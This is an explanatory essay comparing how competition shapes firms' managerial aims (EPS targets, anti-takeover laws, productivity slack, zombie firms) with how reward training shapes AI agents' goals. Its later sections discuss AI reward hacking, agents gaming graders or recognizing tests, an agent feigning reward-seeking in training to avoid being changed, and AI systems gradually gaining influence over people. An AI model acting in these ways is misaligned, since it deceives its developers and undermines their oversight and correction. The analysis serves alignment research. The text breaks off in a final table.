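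Managers may pursue earnings per share (EPS) for several reasons. In the sample that Bakke and colleagues studied, 41% of companies in an average year tied executive bonuses to EPS. Ben-David and Chinco add that stock analysts often predict a share price by multiplying forecast EPS by a past price-to-earnings ratio. A manager who wants a high share price might therefore pursue EPS only as long as investors respond to it.

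Ben-David and Chinco write that maximizing earnings per share (EPS) "is what CEOs are doing right now", although they accept that no chief executive decides everything this way. They say it doesn't matter whether the theory explains 60% or 95% of decisions, since the share is clearly not zero. That is a fair reason to develop the theory, but it leaves open how many managers have this aim and how often they act on it. In *Capital Budgeting For EPS Maximizers* (2025), they report that a simple version of the theory explains how acquirers pay for the companies they buy and why companies invest more when they have more cash. Jensen also expected managers who want a larger company to invest more when they have more cash.

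### Why behaviour may not reveal the aim

The same acquisition can come from quite different aims. Let a be what a manager earns for each million dollars of extra size, t what his enjoyment of that size is worth to him, and b what he loses for each million dollars of lost value. He will accept a deal that adds S million dollars of size and destroys L million dollars of value if

(a + t)S > bL.

The manager's decisions depend on the sum of a, the pay he expects from growth, and t, his enjoyment of it. An economist who watches him buy companies under one contract may learn roughly how large that sum is, but not how much of it is enjoyment. Even an economist who could read the contract might not know how much the manager expects growth to raise his future pay. The pay-ratio rule helps separate a from t because it reduced a and presumably didn't change t.

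Even if a later study showed that t is large for some managers, it would not be clear what they enjoy about running a larger company. Bebchuk and Grinstein mention power, prestige and perquisites, and a larger company is also harder to take over, as Singh found in Britain. To isolate the desire for safety, an economist could look for a change in takeover law that protected managers of small companies as well as large ones. Managers who had expanded for safety should then expand less, while those who wanted prestige should carry on. The desire for prestige would be harder to isolate this way, because it is hard to imagine a law that would stop large companies from bringing prestige.

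Overconfidence, which Roll blamed for bad takeovers, is also hard to distinguish from a taste for size. Cutting the reward for size would not stop an overconfident manager from making large acquisitions, because he would still believe in them, so he would look like a manager who enjoys size. The two would respond differently to convincing evidence that a deal would lose money, but outsiders rarely know what evidence a manager has seen or whether he believed it.

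Asking managers is not much more reliable. An executive is unlikely to tell shareholders that he bought a company to reach a bonus target, and he may believe that the deal was good for them.

Changing managers' rewards, like the early tests of Baumol's model, can reveal their aims only when they have enough slack to act on them.

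## How strongly do real markets remove firms with other aims?

Companies don't publish how much slack their managers have, so the closest thing economists can measure is productivity, the amount a firm produces from its inputs. Plants in the same industry differ greatly in productivity, so competition does not quickly remove every firm that falls short of the best.

### How far apart are plants in the same industry?

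Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. A plant that is 10% more productive than its rivals this year is typically still 6% to 8% more productive next year.

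The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) gives newer figures for 86 manufacturing industries. The table shows the ratio of the 75th-percentile plant's productivity to the 25th-percentile plant's in the average industry.

| Measure of productivity | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, every plant counted equally | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours worked | 2.1 | 2.6 |
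| Output from all inputs, every plant counted equally | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Output from all inputs, plants weighted by inputs | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Part of the gap in output per hour comes from some plants having more machinery, so the gap is smaller when the Bureau counts all inputs. The gap did not narrow on any of the four measures over these 34 years.

Measured productivity differences between plants put a rough upper limit on slack. If a plant at the 25th percentile of productivity can stay open, a plant at the 75th could waste about 40% of its inputs and still match it. The true limit is surely lower, because some of the weaker plants are about to close and some of the measured difference comes from things the data leave out, such as workers' skills. Most surveys also record revenue instead of physical output, so a plant that can charge high prices looks more productive than it is.

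A plant's productivity is also weak evidence of its manager's aims. The manager of a less productive plant may be doing everything possible to earn a profit with old equipment, while the manager of a more productive one spends a tenth of its revenue on things the owners do not want.

### Which plants close?

Markets do remove weak producers. Syverson reports that more productive firms in an industry are more likely to survive, a result that holds in virtually every country, period and industry economists have studied.

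*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries where prices and quantities could be observed separately, and showed that efficiency is only one of the things that keep a plant open. Suppose one concrete plant makes a truckload for $50 and sells it for $55, while another makes a truckload for $60 and sells it for $70 because it has no rival nearby. The first is more efficient, but the second earns twice as much on each truckload. The second also looks more productive in revenue data, because it takes in $1.17 for each dollar of cost, compared with $1.10 for the first. If materials go up by $7 a truckload and neither plant can raise its price, the more efficient plant loses money and the other doesn't.

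Foster and colleagues found that efficient producers tend to charge lower prices. Earlier studies had data only on revenue, so they mixed together the opposing effects of efficiency and demand and understated how much each matters for survival. Differences in demand mattered more than differences in efficiency. Survival therefore depends on profitability, and a manager with a good location can waste some money and still survive. The second concrete plant could spend $4 a truckload on unnecessary staff and still earn more than the first.

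Inefficient firms survive more easily where customers have few other suppliers. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can carry only a short way before it hardens, and compared places with different amounts of construction per square mile. Where demand was dense, builders could choose among several plants, and the least efficient plants could not stay in business. Average productivity was therefore higher, and productivity varied less between plants.

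Competition can also make firms more efficient without closing them. In the early 1980s, Brazilian iron ore became cheap enough to threaten the American and Canadian mines that supplied steelmakers around the Great Lakes. The economist James Schmitz found that these mines roughly doubled their output per hour within a few years, after a long period of little change. Most of the gain came from new work practices at mines that stayed open, so these mines had been running with a lot of slack, which they cut under competitive pressure.

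### When states protected managers from takeovers

A law that protected all managers from takeovers would help show whether some of them expand their companies for safety. Thirty American states passed roughly this kind of law between 1985 and 1991. These business combination laws stop a raider who buys a large stake from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years after the purchase, unless the board agreed beforehand. Raiders in the 1980s often planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the company, so the laws made many raids hard to finance.

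*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) uses the fact that a state's anti-takeover law covers companies incorporated in that state, wherever their plants are. For example, one plant in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company gained protection, but both plants faced the same local economy. Any difference that opened up between them afterwards is evidence of the law's effect.

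Across many such comparisons, production workers' wages rose by about 1% in the protected plants and white-collar wages by about 4%. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their size stayed about the same. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1%.

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers with less to fear from raids mostly want a quiet life, which the economist John Hicks in 1935 called the best of all monopoly profits. Closing a plant means fighting a union, and opening one means months of difficult work. Higher wages may reduce conflict with staff. The results fit badly with Marris's model, which predicts that managers will grow their companies faster once raids become more expensive. They do not fit the safety motive very well either, since managers who had expanded only to protect themselves should have let their companies shrink.

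Giroud and Mueller (2007), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether the harm that US state anti-takeover laws did to companies depended on competition. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is higher in more concentrated industries. In data on 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995, the laws lowered the average company's annual operating income by 0.6 cents per dollar of assets. The loss was 0.1 cents in the most competitive fifth of industries and 1.5 cents in the least competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. Investors seem to have expected this. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell by an average of 0.54% in concentrated industries and hardly moved in others.

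Giroud and Mueller's result suggests that in a competitive industry the threat of a takeover adds nothing to the pressure that rivals already apply. They considered it the first direct evidence for a claim they attributed to Alchian and Friedman, that slack cannot exist in competitive industries. But a company could waste the same amount before and after the law and show no change, and many probably did, given how much productivity varies. The index is also crude, because they calculated it from the sales of publicly traded companies, which left out private and foreign rivals.

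### Did the laws protect anybody?

Lawyers doubted these findings for a different reason. A company's board can defend against a takeover with a poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the raider the right to new shares, diluting the raider's stake until the takeover costs too much. A board can adopt a pill in a day, and Delaware's highest court approved the defense in 1985. Catan and Kahan (2016) therefore argued in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* that the finance studies rested on a false assumption about how much extra protection the laws gave. In NYU Law's *Adverse Reaction*, Kahan says that to a takeover lawyer such laws "matter very, very little, if at all."

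The before-and-after comparison has problems too. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had passed an older type of takeover law, which gave managers very strong protection until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Massachusetts had one from 1976 and passed its business combination law in 1989. A study that begins in 1976 treats managers there as exposed to raiders for all 13 years, though raiders could do very little for almost half of that time.

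Some companies also lobbied for the new laws. Arizona's was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the Greyhound company had practically written it. A company that expects a raid may already be in trouble, so its later results are poor evidence of what the law did. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt. When they allowed for the older laws, other defences and the companies that had lobbied, the effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant for four of the seven. They still found signs that laws endorsing poison pills mattered, and they did not think economists should abandon this method.

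Baker (2025) is more pessimistic in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. He reproduced Karpoff and Wittry's (2018) results, in which the estimated loss of operating income falls from 1.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar of assets after these adjustments. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, so missing legal details cannot be the whole explanation.

Baker looked instead at the statistical method. States passed their laws in different years, and the usual method sometimes compares newly protected companies with ones that were protected earlier. Suppose a law lowers a company's return by a further half point each year after it takes effect, and one state passes it in 1985 and another in 1988. In 1989 returns fall by half a point in both states, so an economist who compares the two would conclude that the second law did nothing. In other cases the same mistake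 can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Baker used methods that avoid such comparisons and checked whether the gaps between companies appeared at the right time. He found little evidence that the laws had any reliable effect.

If Baker and the lawyers are right, the laws did not weaken the discipline on managers, so we cannot use what happened afterwards to learn what managers do when discipline weakens. Giroud and Mueller's finding that losses were larger in industries with fewer rivals is harder to dismiss, since a general flaw in the method would not obviously produce that pattern. But it relies on the same kind of comparison, so the evidence from concrete and iron ore is a better reason to believe that competition limits slack.

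### Organizations that outlive their purpose

An organization can also survive because people want it to exist, whatever it achieves. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued that poor performance divides the people around a business. Owners want to change it or close it, but workers, suppliers and the surrounding town depend on it and may be strong enough to stop them. One of their examples is Rath, a meatpacker in Waterloo, Iowa, whose workers took a majority of the shares in 1980 and accepted lower pay to keep the plant open.

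Rath went bankrupt three years later, so "permanently" is too strong for some of these cases. Such firms last only as long as someone covers their losses. The *Los Angeles Herald Examiner* lost more than half its readers in a strike, but the Hearst Corporation kept publishing it for two more decades before closing it in 1989.

In *Soccernomics*, Simon Kuper and Stefan Szymanski found that 85 of the 88 clubs in the English Football League of 1923 still existed in 2007–08, though many had lost money for much of that time. Pedro Garcia-del-Barrio and Szymanski estimated that Spanish and English clubs spend on players more as if they were trying to win than to make a profit. Supporters don't switch to a better-run club in the next town, and a rich fan or patient creditor usually rescues a club that runs out of money.

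Selection may favour organizations that cannot change their aims. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that customers, investors and employees prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from stable routines and lines of authority, which are hard to change. An organization that tries to change its mission or basic technology loses this reliability for a time and becomes more likely to fail, even if the new arrangement would be better.

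Suppose an old firm has a 5% chance of closing each year. Its managers could reorganize it to earn more, which would raise that chance to 15% for three years and then lower it to 3%. Firms that reorganize are worth more if they survive those three years, but for the first 19 years they are less likely to still be in business than firms that don't. A founder's unusual aim could therefore persist long after anyone would choose it. But later studies gave mixed support to Hannan and Freeman's argument that reorganizing raises the risk of failure, and some organizations make large changes without much trouble.

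### Lenders who keep firms alive

One condition for Friedman's conclusion was that investors cut off businesses that cannot cover their costs, but banks sometimes keep lending to them. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a company whose assets would sell for $40 million. If the bank closes the company, it must report a loss of $60 million, and its regulator may demand that it raise more capital. If it lends the company another $5 million to pay this year's interest, it can avoid reporting a loss. Economists call companies that survive this way zombies.

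Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) estimated that in the early 2000s, after Japanese land and share prices collapsed, about 30% of the listed Japanese companies they studied depended on subsidized credit from their banks. Healthy companies invested less and hired fewer people where these "zombies" were common, because the zombies held prices down and kept workers who would otherwise have moved. The subsidized firms thus reduced the profits of unsubsidized ones, partly reversing market selection.

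Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, classed listed companies as zombies if they were at least ten years old and their profits had not covered their interest for three years running. In 14 rich countries, the share of listed companies that were zombies rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to about 12% in 2016. They later found that most zombies eventually recovered, but stayed weaker than other companies and often relapsed.

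Zombie firms are good evidence that markets tolerate failure, but not that they tolerate managers with aims other than profit. A zombie firm's manager has hardly any slack to pursue other aims, because whatever the firm earns goes to the bank. Many of these managers are presumably trying to make a profit and failing.

### Foundation-owned companies

Companies controlled by foundations are a clearer case of firms that survive with aims other than profit. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. These foundations have no owners, and their charters typically require them to keep the company going and to spend their income on purposes such as research. Board members cannot take the profits for themselves, and a raider cannot buy control unless the foundation agrees to sell.

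Agency theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly, since no one in charge gains personally from higher profit and the companies face no threat of takeover. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that they did no worse than other companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange in risk-adjusted shareholder returns, accounting profit or market value relative to assets. Thomsen and other colleagues later reported that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. An often-quoted figure from this Danish research is that they are about six times as likely as other companies to last 40 years.

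This is close to what Dutta and Radner would predict for a company that keeps more cash than a profit maximizer would and whose owner refuses to sell. But foundation ownership probably accounts for only part of the sixfold difference, because founders normally give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, when it has already survived the years in which most businesses fail.

These foundations also want profit, which pays for their grants. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that the companies perform better where the foundation keeps its own board at a distance from the company's managers and so behaves more like an outside investor. A foundation can still step in. In late 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its controlling foundation disagreed with the board about how much to change, and most of the independent directors left. The arrangement that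 has lasted in these companies combines an unusual purpose at the top with managers who must earn a commercial return.

### Where other aims survive

A company with an advantage over its weakest surviving rivals, such as a better method or a remote location, can use the extra profit to pay for an aim other than profit, and may do so for decades without anyone noticing. This is likely to be the most common case, because advantages are large and last for years. A company with no advantage needs someone else to pay, such as a bank hiding a loss, a town that wants the jobs or a supporter who wants the team to win. This support ends when the payer runs out of money or patience, as Hearst did.

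An aim that keeps cash in the company, such as a foundation's wish for the company to last, is also less of a threat to its survival than one that uses cash up, such as a manager's wish for a large staff.

Firms with aims other than profit do worst where many competitors sell nearly the same thing, customers can easily switch, new firms can enter cheaply and nobody covers losses. Even there, managers may stop acting on those aims without abandoning them. The iron ore mines, for example, could have gone back to their old work practices if Brazilian ore had become expensive again.

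## In what ways does training on reward resemble competition between firms?

Competition changed how the iron ore mines worked, but it may not have changed what anyone there wanted. Developers who train AI agents on reward are similarly uncertain about what those agents want. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, compares an AI under training with a company that has a humanitarian mission and with a person who means to do good. All three start with ideals and then come under pressure to succeed at something else.

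| | Company | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change from outside | The market | Evolution | The developer tries out different models and training methods |
| Faster change within one individual | Responding to incentives over several years | Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| What pursuing reward would look like | Obsession with the stock price, or with short-term profit, power and brand | Drug addiction, or living for promotions and approval | Pursuing a high score on the current task |

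Kokotajlo is inconsistent about whether companies pursue reward. Beside the entry on stock prices, he asks whether it doesn't describe basically most corporations, but elsewhere he writes that reward-seeking doesn't really happen in human organizations and counts this as evidence against reward-seeking in AI. Both remarks could be right, because "reward" might correspond to a company's profit, its managers' pay, or the measure by which owners judge managers, and each gives a different prediction.

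### Reward as profit

Suppose an agent has several ways of behaving. Let w_i be the probability of behaviour i, r_i the reward it earns, and R̄ the agent's average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that an idealized training method, natural gradient ascent, changes these probabilities according to

dw_i/dt = w_i(r_i − R̄).

Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to describe how types spread through a population. It also describes an industry in which w_i is firm i's share of all capital and r_i is the rate at which its capital grows. A firm gains share when its capital grows faster than the average, just as a behaviour becomes more common in training when it earns more reward than the average.

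In an invented example, a coding agent earns reward when its code passes tests. At first it acts like a reward-seeking agent in 10% of its attempts, like an agent that wants tests to pass in 30%, and like one that wants short code in 60%. Reward-seeking and test-passing both earn 10, while writing short code earns 8. Training eliminates the preference for short code but keeps the other two in their original ratio, so the agent ends up seeking reward in 25% of its attempts and trying to pass tests in 75%. If test-passing earned 9.9, it would also disappear, but it would lose ground to reward-seeking only a twentieth as fast as the preference for short code does. Ordinary gradient training also concentrates on the behaviours with the highest reward, but it does not preserve the ratio between equally rewarded ones.

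Economists found a similar link between learning and selection much earlier. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which one person's learning from rewards follows the same equation as an evolving population, provided that each learning step is very small. An agent that keeps exploring departs from this equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that in a standard model exploration adds a term that acts like mutation and pushes the agent towards trying every action equally often.

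On this reading, the agent doesn't have to know that reward exists. If training lasts long enough, it eliminates proxies that reduce reward, but other proxies can persist. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the same logic to the patterns inside a neural network that influence its choices, and concludes that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

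### Reward as pay

A manager responds to a bonus because he wants the money and expects to get it. An agent responds to reward this way only if it seeks reward. Such an agent would change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the reward had changed, much as some chief executives did when their pay stopped depending on firm size. If the developer credibly announced that short answers would earn more reward, the agent would shorten its answers at once. An agent that fitted the profit reading would keep giving long answers until training had rewarded enough short ones.

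The weakness of this reading is that managers wanted money before any company hired them, while an agent may never observe its reward or care about it. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, expect that AIs will probably work for people by default, without being paid. They suggest that economists could replace the wage in principal-agent models with something the AI needs, such as computing power.

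### Reward as an imperfect measure

The developer can also be compared to a firm's owner, and reward to the owner's measure of performance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every situation. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A person paid by the box will walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

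Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw two practical lessons from contract theory. Following Holmström and Milgrom, they suggest that if a developer can't reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperative driving, the developer may need to weaken the reward for speed. They also consider the equivalent of selling the firm to its manager, so that he bears all the consequences of his decisions. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue and penalized for bad publicity, as well as being scored on its tags.

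Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the argument about measurement into a formula. If λ is the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the developer's real goal, then the agent acts as if a quality that the developer values at w were worth

- λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation gives that quality a weight of r
- (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation ignores it

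Suppose a developer values working code and readable code equally, the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, only working code earns reward, and r = w. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on making the code work, and the developer loses about 5% of the best attainable value. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends 99% of its effort on making the code work, and the developer loses 23%.

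Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. A developer who builds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. This assumes each check takes separate work. An AI judge that could read a whole attempt and notice many kinds of fault would weaken the result.

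"Proxy" means something different in the measurement reading than in the profit reading. To the developer, reward is a proxy, so an agent that pursues it perfectly will still neglect readable code. Compared with other agents in training, though, that agent resembles the profit maximizer. Wang and Huang's formula does not distinguish agents that pursue reward from agents that pursue something else, because it relies on Friedman's as-if argument.

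### How much can agency theory say about AI?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued against a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that seek influence. Hanson wrote that this forecast did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Agents in that literature extract rents, meaning that they gain more than the least they would have accepted, but the rents are usually modest.

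Carlier and Davidson replied that Christiano's story does not need large rents. AI systems could gain influence at an ordinary rate and do the damage later. Similarly, an employee could save her ordinary wages, buy a gun and shoot her employer, which would not be an agency cost in any model of shirking.

Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had hardly studied the relevant cases. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the agent can never do something the principal hadn't thought of. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson replied that the burden of proof falls on people who think AI is radically different from ordinary agency problems. Carlier and Davidson have the better argument about the evidence, since a model that assumes there are no surprises cannot show that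 surprises are unlikely. But economists have studied agents who change their relationship with the principal, such as Shleifer and Vishny's manager who makes himself expensive to replace.

### Whole firms and single attempts

Competition acts on a firm's overall profit, so the concrete plant with no rival nearby could pay for unnecessary staff with the extra profit from its location. Training usually compares attempts by one agent, often at the same task, so every attempt has the same advantages. An attempt that wastes effort will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will make it less common. Training also acts directly on reward, whereas a firm can survive with low profit as long as it has cash. For both reasons, proxies that reduce reward are less likely to last in trained agents than aims that reduce profit are to last in firms.

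Markets work partly by closing firms, which loses a firm's good practices along with its manager's expensive tastes. Training adjusts one network in small steps, so it can weaken a habit that lowers reward without losing the skills around it. But small steps can miss better strategies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without discovering some ways of gaming their reward, because they never try them. An industry with a hundred founders might include one who tries an unusual strategy, while a single agent is more like Alchian's grasshopper, which climbs the rock it is on. So, compared with closing firms, adjustment makes proxies less likely when the agent sometimes tries something better, and more likely when it never does.

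### Credit for each step

A firm's annual profit combines the results of thousands of decisions. Training scores each attempt separately, which makes it easier to identify the behaviour that led to a high score. But the score for a long attempt may be as coarse as a firm's accounts. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), an AI agent may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before it receives any reward, and one wrong action at turn three can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

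Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) pointed out in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* that organizations have the same difficulty. Many of an organization's actions have no immediate payoff and only prepare for later actions. A research department may deserve the credit for a product that the sales department launches ten years later.

When a whole attempt is rewarded at once, training can reinforce habits that contributed nothing to its success. If an agent happened to reread its instructions more often in the attempts that succeeded, training would make it reread them more often. Over many attempts such accidents mostly cancel out, but this takes longer when the attempts are long and the developer can run fewer of them. A company has only a few years of accounts to learn from, so accidental proxies of this kind are probably less common in trained agents than in firms.

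Developers can score an agent's steps as well as its result. This should reduce accidental habits, but it rewards intermediate achievements directly, like a bonus for revenue. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to assign credit turn by turn, notes that such methods often need people or other models to label the steps. If these labelers give higher scores to plans that look thorough, the agent may learn to produce such plans whether or not they help.

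### Pressure and slack

Levitt and March (1988) observed that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of success. A company that reaches its target may stop looking for improvements. When reward is a matter of degree, training has no such target, because in the replicator equation an attempt that scores 9 against an average of 8 gains as much as one that scores 2 against an average of 1. Training also selects far more often than a market does. A more profitable firm may need decades to pull well ahead of its rival, while a developer may score many attempts in a single training run. This frequent, even pressure makes proxies that lower reward less likely to survive.

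Many rewards are pass-or-fail, however. If an agent earns one point when its code passes every test and nothing otherwise, and it can easily pass, it has slack, like a manager whose firm is sure to earn its minimum profit. It can write the code in any style, or spend effort on something else, without losing reward.

A proxy that never conflicts with reward during training also needs no slack to survive. Firms have such proxies too, but they stay in the market, so they lose money as soon as a proxy conflicts with profit. Training often ends before people use the agent. If the agent's goal then diverges from reward, it goes uncorrected until the developer retrains or withdraws the agent. Proxies that looked harmless are therefore more likely to persist in a trained agent than in a firm, unless the developer keeps training the agent while it is in use.

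### Understanding the criterion

Managers know their company needs profit. Evolution could not make people knowingly pursue the spread of their genes because, as *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out, they lacked that concept until recently. A language model learns concepts such as helpfulness from the text it first trains on, and that text may also teach it what reward is.

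An agent that understands what earns reward is less likely to pursue a crude proxy, because something that merely went with reward on old tasks may not do so on new ones, where an agent pursuing it will do worse. But an agent that wants something else might also use this understanding to seek reward during training and avoid being changed, much as Baumol's sales maximizer cuts output to keep the owners content. Training cannot separate this agent from a reward-seeking one as long as both earn the same reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the agent. It adds that the selection model leaves out how an agent's own reflection might change its aims.

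### Who sets the criterion?

A developer chooses the reward and can change it after noticing an unwanted proxy, whereas nobody designs the conditions under which firms survive, though governments and lenders alter them. Wang and Huang point out that developers can also examine a reward model, a system trained to score an agent's work, and calculate in advance which qualities the agent will neglect. Owners can rarely do this with the people who judge their managers. The developer's control should make unwanted proxies less likely, if the developer recognizes them.

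A developer that tests finished agents and releases only the best adds its own selection criterion, which corresponds to the market in Kokotajlo's table. One useful test is to offer an agent a credible reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants only reward on the current task will accept and reveal its motive, but an agent that wants to be released will refuse. If developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes their tests, they may also teach it to recognize tests.

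### Aims that people bring with them

A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that training on reward shapes the agent itself, while competition between firms acts on people whose aims have already formed. Managers learned in families and schools to enjoy status and comfort, and competition only limits how far they can indulge these tastes. Managers who pursue size may therefore be evidence of what people are like, and little evidence of what selection on profit produces. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted a similar difference, that employees come with their own preferences, while an AI's goal is, in principle, the one its designer gives it. They added that a conflict can still arise once the AI has a reward function that differs from what people want.

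The difference is smaller for agents built on language models, which learn to predict human writing before they train on reward. They may therefore begin reward training with tendencies from that writing, somewhat as a new manager brings habits from an earlier job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that such agents acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and that economists' models therefore suit them.

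Incentives also change people's aims, as they did in Besley and Ghatak's workforce. Kokotajlo describes several ways this can happen to a company with a mission. It may abandon the mission openly, or keep its wording but change its meaning. It may also grow tenfold by hiring people for ordinary jobs in sales and law, until proposals to serve the mission in unusual ways rarely succeed. An AI under training might similarly keep a principle such as honesty but interpret it more loosely, because following it strictly sometimes lowered its reward.

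Imagining an AI as a group of people can mislead. In the discussion of *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, a forum post that proposes trying out AI safety plans on companies, one critic observed that two networks with different designs will often behave differently. When they do, a prediction based on the same imagined team must be wrong for at least one of them.

The objection is a strong reason not to assume that trained agents will want what managers want, such as a large staff or an easy life. It does much less to weaken the results about selection and slack, which hold regardless of where an aim came from. In the coding example, the wish to pass tests survived because it earned as much reward as any other aim, and it would have survived equally well if the agent had learned it from human writing.

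## Do agents trained on reward pursue reward or things that went with it?

Suppose a person trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a button that gives it reward each time it succeeds. Afterwards the robot may want the trash in the can, or it may want the reward. Watching it work will not show which, because putting trash in the can has always brought the reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, used this example to argue that trained agents will mostly not pursue reward. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without reward. The robot would be a reward optimizer if it pressed the button itself and left the trash on the floor.

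### Why reward might not become the goal

Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, its network is processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing trash that comes into view. If the network is not processing anything about reward at that moment, there is no computation about reward for training to strengthen.

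Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, which wouldn't help the robot get the clean floors it wants. The robot would even have a reason to avoid the button, since if it came to care about the button, it would stop picking up trash. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason, since they don't want to stop caring about things they care about now, such as their dogs.

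Mathematicians have proved that some training methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, which seems to contradict the claim that trained agents need not pursue reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that explores far more than a real one could. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and if it never presses a button that gives reward, it never gets reward for pressing it.

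Turner also answers the argument that training selects for reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, in the earlier coding example, training kept reward-seeking and test-passing in their original ratio when both earned 10. This is his best point, since it does not depend on what happens inside the network. But it covers only goals that always coincide with reward in training. If some levels contain a red object that is not the goal, an agent that seeks red objects earns less reward there than one that seeks reward.

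Kokotajlo gives the opposing argument. Whenever an agent wants something other than reward, pursuing it may lower the agent's reward on some training task, and training will then push the agent towards pursuing reward. An agent that understands its situation earns the most reward by trying to earn it. He also lists the replies that tasks that penalize other goals might be rare or absent, and that training stops after a finite number of steps.

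In 2022 Turner asked why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2023 he limited his argument to methods that adjust the policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment. Developers train language models with such methods, so the argument still applies to them. But language models are trained on text about graders, tests and rewards before their first task, and in a note added in 2025 Turner conceded that he had not understood how learning from text would allow thoughts about reward early in reward training. He now says that the question has to be settled by evidence.

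### When it pays to track reward

Critics of Turner's argument give the example of an agent that chooses between two buttons, only the left of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to press left. If the developer stops training and swaps the rewards, it keeps pressing left forever. Even if training resumes, it learns slowly. In the simplest training method, an unrewarded press doesn't change the network, so the agent learns only when it happens to press right, perhaps once in a thousand turns.

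Now suppose the network can remember its recent presses and payoffs, and during training the developer swaps the buttons' payoffs on about one turn in a hundred. The better button pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. After a long run of success, the chance that the payoffs have swapped is about 5% after one failure, 20% after two in a row, and 51% after three. The agent does best to switch after the third failure, and a network with enough training learns to do roughly this. It then follows the payoff even after the developer has stopped adjusting the network. So a training method that only strengthens what came before reward can produce an agent that tracks reward.

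Agents that plan can be designed to pursue reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, picks moves by estimating its chance of winning, which is what it is rewarded for.

Unlike the network with a memory, which sees its payoffs, a language model usually does not see its reward. It has to use the instructions, the test results or sometimes the grading code to infer what will score well. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on how varied its training is.

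The replicator equation gives a simple model of this. Suppose an agent initially thinks about its grader in one attempt out of a thousand, and that doing so helps a little on each task until the agent has learned the tricks specific to that task. Suppose also that the advantage on one task, added up over training, raises the odds of reward-seeking by 10.5%. If thinking about the grader carries over to every other task and the tricks do not, these gains compound across tasks.

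| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that seek reward after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
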